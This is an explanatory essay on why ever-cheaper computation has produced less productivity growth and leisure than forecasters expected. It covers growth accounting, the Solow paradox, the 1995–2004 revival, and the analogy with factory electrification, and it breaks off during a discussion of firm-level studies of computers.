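# Why cheap computation has not yet produced the expected leisure or productivity growth

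## Falling computing costs and the measures of productivity and leisure

Since the 1950s the cost of computation has fallen further than the price of any other good or service on record. In the early decades of that fall, many people expected it to bring rapid economic growth, much shorter working hours, or both. In the United States, productivity grew slowly for most of the years after 1973, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up from about 1995 to 2004 and has picked up again since 2019. American working hours fell far less than the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930, although some measures of leisure have risen.

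Productivity and leisure can each rise without the other. Whether cheap computing has disappointed therefore depends partly on which of the two people expected it to raise, and on how statisticians measure them.

### The price of a computation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) traced the cost of calculation from clerks with pencil and paper to the desktop machines of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiplies them in about 80. For each machine, he estimated the cost of owning and running it, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and compared that with the amount of calculation it could do. He measured the oldest devices by their speed of addition and recent ones by benchmark tests, which time a computer on a fixed set of demanding programs.

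The inflation-adjusted price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the decline coming after the mid-1940s. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and until the Second World War calculation improved about as fast as the rest of the economy.

Nordhaus also compared the price of computing with wages. The table lists the median device of each period and how long a person had to work, at that period's wages, to pay for a million computations.

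| Period | Computing power (hand calculation = 1) | Labour time that paid for a million computations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | 278 hours |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 31 hours |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 4 minutes |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.14 seconds |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 5 millionths of a second |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 30 billionths of a second |

The figures from before 1945 are rough, and estimates of a given early machine's speed can differ by a factor of three. The series also covers only calculation, not software, networks or portability. Nordhaus thought the true fall in cost was, if anything, larger, because most of what a modern computer does was unavailable at any price in 1900.

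Official US statistics show computing prices falling much more slowly than Nordhaus's estimates do. The government's price index for computers and peripherals fell 17.8% a year relative to other prices between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell 57.5% a year between 1990 and 2002 (both are logarithmic rates, which exceed ordinary percentage falls when change is fast). The gap arises partly because the agencies priced a computer's features and components, while Nordhaus priced the work it did. It also arises partly because a computer is no longer mainly a device for calculating. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The choice of index affects measured productivity because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index falls too slowly, they understate output growth.

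Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the approach to 2022. They found that the cost of computation on ordinary processors had fallen about a hundredfold since 2000, but that the decline had slowed. Their averages convert to annual declines of roughly 36% up to 2005, 19% over the next decade and 3% after 2015. The cost of computation on graphics processors, which chipmakers designed for video but which now do most AI computation, kept falling by about 17% a year after 2015. The research group Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021.

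The decline has since sped up, at least for AI hardware. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses the peak speeds in chip specifications, and real workloads can run well below those. Better software lowers costs further. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models.

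### What people expected

TIME magazine put computers on its cover in April 1965, when the United States had about 22,500 of them. According to TIME's later account of the issue (2015), the IBM economist Joseph Froomkin expected automation to bring a 20-hour working week, "perhaps within a century". More radical forecasters foresaw an economy that employed as little as 2% of the workforce. TIME's 1966 essay *The Futurists* predicted that by 2000 machines would produce so much that every American would in effect be independently wealthy.

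The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress made a more careful forecast in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Congress had set up the commission amid fears of mass unemployment, and its members included Solow and Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM. The commissioners rejected the idea that the country was on the verge of a "glut of productivity" that would make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, compared with 2% a year over the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. They thought technical change might speed up further but expected no sharp break in the coming decade. Even so, they pointed out that growth of 3% a year would double output per hour in about 24 years, not much more than half a working life. They had no doubt that Americans would take some of the gain as free time.

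### Productivity and growth accounting

The commission measured inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, which economists now call labour productivity. This does not measure technology alone, because an hour's work also yields more when the worker has better tools, more schooling or better health, not only when someone invents a better method.

Growth accounting separates some of these influences. It splits the growth of output into the part that comes from more labour and capital and the part that does not. In its simplest form the identity is

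y = αk + (1 − α)h + a

Here y is the growth rate of real output, k the growth rate of capital (buildings, machines, software) and h the growth rate of hours worked. The weight α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. Economists use income shares as weights because they assume that, in competitive markets, each input earns what it adds to output. The term a is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that measured growth in capital and hours worked does not explain.

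Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and hours worked 1%, and capital receives a third of income. Capital then contributes about 1.3 percentage points of the growth and labour about 0.7. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity. Because it is calculated as a remainder, it includes the effects of new techniques and better organisation as well as any errors in measuring the other terms.

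Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the growth of labour productivity:

y − h = α(k − h) + a

In the example, labour productivity grows 2%. One percentage point comes from the increase in capital per hour worked, which economists call capital deepening, and the other from growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

A steep fall in the price of computers can have little effect on the whole economy if computers earn a small share of national income. Economists can separate computers from other capital and weight the growth of each by its share of income. If computers earn 1% of national income and the stock of computing power grows 30% in a year, they add 0.3 percentage points to economic growth. Nordhaus calculated that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. The same rate of improvement would therefore have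 raised living standards far less in 1945 than in 2000.

Another reason he gave for caution is that the value of an extra computation falls along with its price. He estimated that the computing power available per hour worked in the United States rose from about one unit in the middle of the twentieth century to about a trillion in 2005. People used the first units for the most valuable tasks, such as payrolls and ballistics, and later ones for tasks that would not have been worth doing at the old price. The trillionfold increase in computing power therefore raised output per hour by a far smaller factor.

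The opposing argument is that computing is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. The price of electricity fell about 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after it came into use, while that of computing power fell 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. If firms redesign their work around such a technology, output can rise by more than the technology's own small share of income would suggest, and the excess appears as TFP growth. This redesign is difficult, however. Coyle and Hampton concluded that, in the years they studied, firms lacked the accompanying investment and organisational change, and computing power was in no way the binding constraint on productivity.

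### More output or fewer hours

A gain in productivity can go into more output, fewer hours, or a mixture. Take a self-employed bookkeeper who processes 10 invoices an hour at $2 each and works 40 hours a week. New software, whose cost we can ignore, doubles her speed to 20 invoices an hour. If the price per invoice and the prices of the things she buys stay the same, her pay rises from $20 to $40 an hour. She now has choices such as these:

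| | Hours a week | Invoices | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 40 | 400 | $800 |
| All of the gain as output | 40 | 800 | $1,600 |
| All of the gain as time | 20 | 400 | $800 |
| A mixture | 30 | 600 | $1,200 |

Her labour productivity is 20 invoices an hour in each of the last three rows. A statistician who knew only that figure could not tell whether she was earning more, working less, or both. She might also do neither. If every bookkeeper buys the software and competition halves the price of an invoice, she still needs 40 hours to earn $800, and her customers get the gain through lower prices.

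When her hourly pay does rise from $20 to $40, an hour off costs her twice as much in lost earnings, which gives her a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she can also earn her old income in half the time, and people usually want more free time as they become richer. This gives her a reason to work less, which economists call the income effect.

A thought experiment separates the income and substitution effects. Suppose the bookkeeper earns her new rate of $40 an hour but must pay a flat fee of $800 a week. At 40 hours she still has $800 to spend, as she did before the raise, but each extra hour now pays twice as much. If she responds by working 46 hours, the six additional hours are the substitution effect. If the fee is then abolished and she cuts back to 36 hours because she has $800 a week more to spend, the ten-hour drop is the income effect. Overall,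 doubling her hourly pay has shortened her week by four hours, and she takes most of the gain as money.

The numbers are invented, and economic theory does not determine how hours respond to higher pay. Hours fall as pay rises if the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect, and stay the same however productive people become if the two cancel. In standard models of economic growth, leisure per person is stable over the long run, which is close to the second case, but Ramey and Francis cite other scholars who believe that leisure rose dramatically over the twentieth century.

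Most people also have less choice than the bookkeeper, because an employer sets their hours. In 1966 the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress complained that industry tended to make people choose between an arbitrary work pattern and no job at all. President Johnson had asked its members how long the working day, week, year and lifetime should be, but after many hours of research and debate they reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation.

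### Counting leisure

Leisure usually means the time left after paid work, unpaid household work and personal care such as sleeping and washing. Studies differ on whether they count activities such as gardening or playing with children as leisure or work, and a measure that subtracts only paid hours counts time spent doing laundry as leisure.

Labour productivity is output divided by paid hours, so it does not measure leisure. A family that buys a washing machine may gain several hours of leisure a week, but productivity statistics will not include those hours. A worker who moves from five days to four and produces a fifth less gains a free day with no change in productivity. Slack time during paid hours can also increase leisure without raising measured productivity. If a bookkeeper employed for 40 hours a week used software to finish by lunchtime and spent the afternoon reading the news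 at her desk, her recorded hours would stay at 40 and her measured output per hour would not change.

The change in leisure also depends on whether it is measured over a week or a lifetime. The commissioners of 1966 expected extra leisure to come partly as longer holidays, sabbaticals and earlier retirement, but the weekly hours of people in work don't reflect time spent in retirement. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, estimated that the hours a person in the United Kingdom could expect to have for leisure and unpaid work over a lifetime rose by 60% between 1931 and 2011, mainly because people lived longer and spent many more years in retirement. The increase was considerably larger than Keynes would have expected, even though the 15-hour week never arrived. The total includes housework, however, so it does not measure leisure alone.

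## Computers and US productivity growth, 1973 to 2019

American labour productivity grew quickly for a quarter of a century after the Second World War and slowly for more than two decades after 1973. Growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s but had slowed again by about 2005. The table gives the average growth rate for each period from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, which covers private businesses outside farming. The last three columns show how many percentage points of each rate growth accounting attributes to total factor productivity (TFP), capital deepening and changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more schooling.

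| Period | Labour productivity growth, % a year | TFP | Capital deepening | Workforce make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Many economists date the revival from 1995 or 1996 instead of 1997, which makes little difference. The annual rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* average 3.1% for 1996 to 2004 and 1.4% for 2005 to 2018. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019* also gives an average of 1.4% for 2007 to 2019. At that rate, output per hour takes about 50 years to double, roughly twice as long as at the post-war rate.

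### The slowdown and Solow's remark

Labour productivity growth fell by almost two percentage points after 1973, and all of the fall was in total factor productivity (TFP). Businesses kept equipping their workers, and capital deepening contributed slightly more to growth than before, but businesses stopped getting more output from the same quantity of labour and capital. Economists have blamed oil shocks, regulation and a shortage of new inventions outside computing, among other things, and have not agreed on a cause.

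Computers were too scarce in 1973 to be an obvious cause of the slowdown in productivity growth, although some economists later argued that firms lost output while learning to use them. It is more puzzling that productivity growth stayed low through the 1980s, as businesses bought computers in huge numbers.

Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark was an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out*, his New York Times review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They said they did not need to show any break in productivity growth, because the results would depend on how effectively firms used the new machines. Solow called this a cop-out. He thought they, "like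 everyone else", were somewhat embarrassed that an apparent technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

Solow complained that Cohen and Zysman had announced a revolution but excused themselves from providing evidence for it. He did not claim that computers were useless, and he offered no explanation for the slowdown. He did mention that it had also happened in Japan, and a slowdown in every rich country is hard to blame on the failings of American managers.

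### The small share of computers in the economy

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, replied that computers were not everywhere when measured by their share of national income, the measure that matters in growth accounting. If computers earn 1% of income and their stock grows 25% a year, they add only 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that would have grown 2% grows 2.25% instead, a difference that is hard to distinguish from business-cycle fluctuations. Productivity growth had slowed by about 1.5 percentage points in the early 1970s. To make up that loss with their stock growing 25% a year, computers would have had to earn 6% of national income.

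No statistical agency records what computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it. They assumed that a dollar invested in computers earns the same return as a dollar invested in anything else, after subtracting the asset's loss in value. That return averaged 12.3% a year from 1970 to 1992. Computers also lost 24.3% of their value each year, mainly through obsolescence, so they had to earn 36.6 cents a year per dollar of their value. Other equipment and buildings had to earn only 15.4 cents.

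Even with this high rate of earnings, computers received an average of only 0.6% of business income over the period, because they were a small part of the capital stock. Their share peaked at 1.1% in 1989. The stock of computers grew 27.6% a year and contributed 0.16 percentage points of the 2.77% annual growth in output. All other capital contributed about six times as much. Computers added even less to living standards, since around two-thirds of their earnings went to cover depreciation. After subtracting it, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution at 0.06 points a year.

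Computers might be worth far more to a business than an ordinary machine, in which case their income share would understate their effect. Oliner and Sichel tested this using the most favourable estimates they could find. A study of 367 large firms by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, based on a market research company's annual survey, implied that computers earned 81% a year instead of 36.6%. Using that return raised computers' estimated contribution for 1987 to 1991 from 0.16 to 0.35 points. When Oliner and Sichel instead assumed that investment in capital spread knowledge to other firms on a very large scale, the estimate for 1970 to 1992 was 0.32 points. Both figures are roughly double the original estimate but far below 1.5 points.

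A wider definition of computing makes a bigger difference. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, a later study by Oliner and Sichel (2000), counted software and communications equipment along with computers, a group economists call information technology (IT). Investment in IT supplied 0.45 percentage points of the 1.43% annual growth in labour productivity from 1974 to 1990, or nearly a third. Computing was therefore already visible in the productivity statistics when Solow wrote. Growth was low because the contribution from nearly everything else had shrunk, and the small-share calculation does not explain why.

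In 1994 Oliner and Sichel predicted that computers would probably remain a small part of the capital stock and that more spending on them would not, by itself, produce a big pick-up in growth. The forecast was poor, because the pick-up began within two years.

### The revival of 1995 to 2004

Almost nobody predicted the resurgence in productivity growth, and official statisticians did not recognise it at first. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reports that the first official estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.8%. A year later, better data on hours and output had raised it to 1.9%, and by 2007 it was 2.7%. (The yearly rates used above, from a still later revision, put it at 2.1%.) In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, expected productivity growth of 1.2% a year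 over the coming decade. Four years later its ten-year forecast was 2.7%.

Cheaper computing can raise productivity in two ways. Firms that make computers and chips can produce far more computing power from the same labour and materials, which counts as total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the computer industry. Firms in other industries can buy the cheaper machines and equip their workers better, which counts as capital deepening.

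Efficiency in making computers is hard to observe directly, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while chipmakers pay about the same as before for labour and materials, chipmakers must be getting more output from their inputs to stay in business. Falling profit margins could also make prices fall, but Intel's margins rose in these years. To measure the contribution of computer use to growth, they used the 1994 method of multiplying income shares by growth rates. They then compared the first half of the 1990s with the second.

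| Source of the change in labour productivity growth, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using IT (more IT capital per hour worked) | 0.46 |
| Making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Making other chips | 0.11 |
| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.32 |
| Other capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Workforce make-up | −0.13 |
| Total (rounded) | 1.05 |

Using IT and making computers together explain about two-thirds of the acceleration. The change since 1994 came more from quantities than from theory. The stock of computer hardware was now growing 36% a year, twice as fast as in the early 1990s, and its income share had risen to 1.8%. Making computers and the chips inside them supplied nearly two-fifths of TFP growth, even though computers made up little more than 1% of business output. Online commerce was still too small to matter. Oliner and Sichel generously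 guessed that it had saved businesses 0.2% of one year's output by 1999.

Jorgenson and colleagues found a similar split for a longer period and a broader measure of output, which includes the services people get from their own homes and cars. In their data, labour productivity growth rose from 1.49% a year from 1973 to 1995 to 2.70% a year from 1995 to 2000. Using IT accounted for 0.61 percentage points of the increase and producing it accounted for 0.34, together almost 80% of the total.

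After 2000 the sources of productivity growth changed. The technology stock boom collapsed, IT investment slowed sharply, and IT equipment prices fell more slowly. Labour productivity growth nevertheless rose again, to 3.09% a year in 2000–05. IT accounted for only 24% of the increase over the slow growth rate before 1995. Most of the rest came from other kinds of capital and from total factor productivity (TFP) outside the IT industries. Part of the contribution from other capital was due to a slight fall in hours worked, which raised capital per hour even without new investment. TFP may have risen because firms finished reorganising around computers they had bought earlier, or because of the business cycle or stiffer competition, but growth accounting cannot distinguish between these explanations.

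### Did computers help the firms that used them?

Growth accounting estimates the contribution from using IT by taking what firms spent on it and assuming a normal rate of return, without measuring what they actually gained. If businesses wasted their money, the estimated contribution would be much the same, and the waste would appear as lower TFP. Different assumptions give very different estimates. For computer hardware alone in the late 1990s, Karl Whelan estimated a contribution of 0.8 points a year to output growth, while Michael Kiley estimated a negative contribution because he subtracted the output lost to disruption while firms install new machines. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley subtracted too much, since even mature computer systems need constant support.

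In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) looked for productivity gains from computers in 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. They ranked the industries by the share of their investment that went into computers. If computers raise productivity, it should grow faster in industries that invest more heavily in them.

US industries one standard deviation above average in computer investment gained roughly 10% per decade in output per worker relative to the average industry, but nearly all of this came from the 28 industries that made computers and related equipment. Among industries that only used computers, the advantage of heavier investors peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s, faded after 2001 and had vanished by 2009. When technology use was measured instead by how many of 17 advanced technologies (such as robots and computer-controlled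 machine tools) factories had adopted, the gains were larger in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was little further gain after 1999.

From the 1990s, output in the computer-using industries fell relative to other industries, and employment fell faster, so output per worker rose. If 100 workers make 1,000 units and a few years later 80 workers make 900, output per worker has risen from 10 to 11.25 even though the industry produces less. The fall in output was surprising because a firm whose costs fall can cut its prices and sell more, so productive industries ought to expand. Acemoglu and colleagues considered whether customers did not want more of these goods when prices fell, but that would not explain why the quantity sold declined. Price indexes that missed improvements in quality could not explain the decline either, because sales also fell in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

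Defenders of the computer revolution have two replies, both of which the study acknowledges. The first is that most American workers are outside manufacturing, and the gains may have been larger in services. However, Kevin Stiroh found in an earlier study that the IT-related gains of the 1990s were at least as strong in manufacturing, which weakens this reply. The second, more serious reply is that comparing industries shows only whether heavy users of computers did better than light users. If computers helped all industries about equally, the comparison would show no benefit, however large it was. The results therefore do not overturn the estimates for the whole economy, but they lack a pattern one would expect if using computers had been as valuable as growth accounting assumes.

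### Gordon's case against computing

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argues that computing matters less than earlier inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. In 1998 he wrote that there was "something wrong with computers" because they were of limited use in many services, extra speed and memory were worth less and less to owners, and much of what people did on them produced nothing.

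In 1999, once the revival was plain, Gordon argued that it was confined to making computers. He first removed the part of the acceleration that he attributed to the business cycle and to changes in how the government measured prices. That left about 0.3 points, the amount computer manufacturing had added, so computer users appeared to have gained nothing. Oliner and Sichel pointed out that this conclusion no longer held after the next revision of the data. Gordon's own updated figure for the underlying acceleration was 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for other causes. Oliner and Sichel also doubted that anyone could separate the trend from the cycle in the middle of a boom.

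By 2000 Gordon accepted that both using and making computers had raised growth, but he found no sign that they had brought faster total factor productivity (TFP) growth outside the computer industry. Jorgenson and colleagues replied that this did not count against computers, because businesses buy more of a good when it becomes cheaper, and the added investment raises output per hour as any ordinary investment does. This is a fair response to the charge that computers failed, but it greatly weakens the claim that they were special, since a general-purpose technology is supposed to do more than earn a normal return.

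In 2004, Gordon argued that the late 1990s had benefited from events that would not recur, such as the invention of the internet and a rush to replace old systems before the year 2000, and that later innovations would be second-rate. Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of about 2.5% a year for the next decade, well above Gordon's forecast, but the actual rate was closer to Gordon's.

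The long record gives some support to his comparison with earlier inventions, because the computer boom lasted only about eight or nine years, while the post-war boom lasted at least 25. Productivity did grow faster in 1997–2005, at 3.3% a year, than in either of the post-war periods before 1973. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson object to drawing forecasts from such a record. They argue that disappointing growth in the past is compatible with optimism about a technology's future, and that one should even expect the two together while an economy is restructuring around it.

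### The return to slow growth

*Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald 2014) showed that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and the long recession that followed, although many people blamed them for it. Annual growth fell from 2.9% in 2004 to an average of 1.7% over the next three years. Fernald also found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that make IT or use it intensively. Data for individual industries and states did not support the idea that the housing and finance bubble caused it. He concluded that growth had returned to normal, close to its pace of 1973 to 1995, after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from IT.

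The economist Brad DeLong at first interpreted Fernald's calculations differently. In *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000* (2014), he wrote that he was "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" revising his beliefs about technological change. Dale Jorgenson, who had co-written the 2.5% projection, also changed his view. According to the Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, he and his later co-authors agreed with Fernald that productivity had slowed before the recession.

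*The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (Syverson, 2016) reported that productivity growth also fell by similar amounts after 2004 in 28 of 29 other countries, and that it still fell in 24 of them with 2008 and 2009 excluded. This makes a purely American cause unlikely.

The best reply to Fernald is that the recession made the slowdown worse even if it did not start it. Productivity growth jumped above 3% in 2009 and 2010, then averaged only 0.8% a year from 2011 to 2018, half its rate just before the crisis. Businesses that expect weak sales invest less, which leaves less capital for each worker. Slower capital deepening explains 34% of the slowdown after 2005, according to calculations by Shawn Sprague of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021). Almost all the rest is slower growth in TFP, which weak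 investment explains less easily. In the 2012 version of his paper, Fernald found that productivity during the recession behaved much as in earlier deep recessions and then returned to its weak trend of the mid-2000s. On this evidence, the slowdown began before the crisis, which may have prolonged it.

A more specific explanation for part of the decline is that productivity growth slowed in computer manufacturing. Atalay, Hortaçsu, Kimmel and Syverson found that TFP grew 15% a year in computer manufacturing and more than 11% in chipmaking between 1987 and 2009, but that both rates had dropped substantially by the early 2010s (quoted in himaginary 2025, *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*). The timing fits the price record, since the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell much more slowly after 2005. The industry had supplied a large part of the country's TFP growth,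 and no other industry took its place.

In the official figures, computing produced its largest productivity gains only after a long delay. The acceleration was brief, but it left productivity at a higher level. Output per hour grew 1.7% a year from 1981 to 1997. If it had continued at that rate, it would have been about 8% lower in 2018 than it was. If the faster growth of 1997 to 2005 had continued, output per hour would have been about 27% higher. Measurement errors might hide some of the growth after 2005, particularly if free online services went uncounted.

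## Electric motors, computers and the reorganisation of firms

Cheap computers may have been slow to raise productivity because firms had to reorganise their work to use them well. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with electric motors. American factories began using motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. David suggested that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's later remark about computers, but about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

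### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts, which Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. The engine turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

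When factory owners first adopted electricity, most replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose General Electric's plan for 17 motors, the most expensive bid, over rival plans to turn the line shafts with large motors. Group drive let a factory stop one department while the rest kept running, and put its workshops in separate wings that line shafts would have had trouble reaching.

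Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving reduced total costs by less than 1%. Fuel savings alone therefore could not have transformed manufacturing.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. This usually cost more to install. The machines in a group rarely needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be fairly small. Separate motors had to meet each machine's peak demand, and their total capacity was often five to seven times as large. But unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them. Removing the overhead shafts also allowed cranes to move heavy pieces around the building and gave workers better light and cleaner air. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

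In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that manufacturers who adopted electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These firms had chosen to electrify, so they may have had more to gain from it than others.

The table combines Devine's figures for the spread of motors with the productivity indexes he took from the economist John Kendrick, converted here so that 1899 equals 100.

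| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour in manufacturing grew a little over 1% a year from 1899 to 1919 and 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Yet the share of electric motors rose slightly more between 1909 and 1919 than in the following decade. The timing suggests productivity depended on how factories used their motors as well as how many they had.

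Devine concluded that unit drive did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. One obstacle was that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their product line to individual motors. Electricity supply was another. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and small firms often could not afford a power plant. In 1919 electric utilities supplied the current for 57% of factories' motor capacity.

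Owners also had little reason to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attributed much of the delay to this. The price of electricity from utilities fell substantially relative to other prices after 1914–17, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new factories around unit drive. Many had a single storey, and their walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting.

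### How much of the surge came from electricity

Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, as one would expect if the cause was a technology that nearly all factories used. Output per unit of capital also rose after falling for decades, and it rose more in industries that had electrified further. This fits the engineers' accounts of factories that needed less shafting and kept their machines busier.

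David and Wright thought electricity was one of several causes of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. After 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and fewer workers left their jobs. Ford's assembly-line methods also spread during the 1920s. Growth-accounting studies, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing TFP growth to electrification.

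The census records of individual factories from this period no longer exist, and for a long time economists had only industry totals. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used reports by North Carolina's labour department instead. He followed 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, while the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Well-managed mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, so he compared the change in each mill's productivity after it electrified with the change in mills that had not switched.

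Mills that electrified gained about 10% in labour productivity and 9% in TFP. Because the two gains are so close, extra machinery and power can explain only a little of the increase in output per worker. Damron found no sign that electrified mills ran more night shifts or made more valuable cloth. He inferred that they had rearranged their machines, although the reports do not describe factory layouts. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water, as David's account predicts. That comparison is weaker evidence because it does not adjust for earlier differences between the mills.

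Electrification raised wages by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and about 3.5% for the best-paid women, but left the lowest wages unchanged.

A gain of 10% is much smaller than the 72% rise in output per hour across American manufacturing in the 1920s. Cotton mills may have had less to gain from a new layout than factories that assembled complicated products, and Damron's method cannot measure the advantage of mills that used electricity from the start. Still, his result makes it harder to attribute most of the rise to electrification.

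Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, questioned David's explanation for the delay, using census figures for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants got cheap current first, and energy-intensive industries had the most to gain from it. They therefore compared how far these industries pulled ahead of others in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away.

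The gains near hydroelectric plants were already visible in 1900. By 1920, being close to a plant had raised productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy intensity by about 10% relative to one at the 25th percentile. Factories near the plants also changed their machinery and mix of occupations within ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the same long delay as the older accounts. They argue that electrification was slow to help the country as a whole because most factories could not yet buy electricity cheaply enough to benefit.

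How employers used the gains depended on the size of local firms. Output and employment both grew in industries and places where firms had been small, while productivity rose without any increase in jobs where firms had been large.

If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, the history of electrification gives only limited support to the idea that reorganisation delays a technology's benefits for decades after it becomes cheap. It also suggests that computing may have started slowly because the computers of the 1970s were too expensive and too limited for most of the work firms wanted done. The two explanations are compatible, because a firm has no reason to redesign its work around a machine that isn't yet worth buying. David stressed in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, that such transitions are contingent and depend on what came before. This is a good reason not to expect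 computers to follow the same timetable as electric motors.

### Computers inside firms

National statistics cannot show whether computers needed the same kind of reorganisation, because answering that requires data on individual firms. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They tested whether firms that added computers faster also raised their productivity faster, measuring the changes over periods of one to seven years. If computers delivered their full benefit as soon as firms installed them, the length of the period would make little difference to the results.

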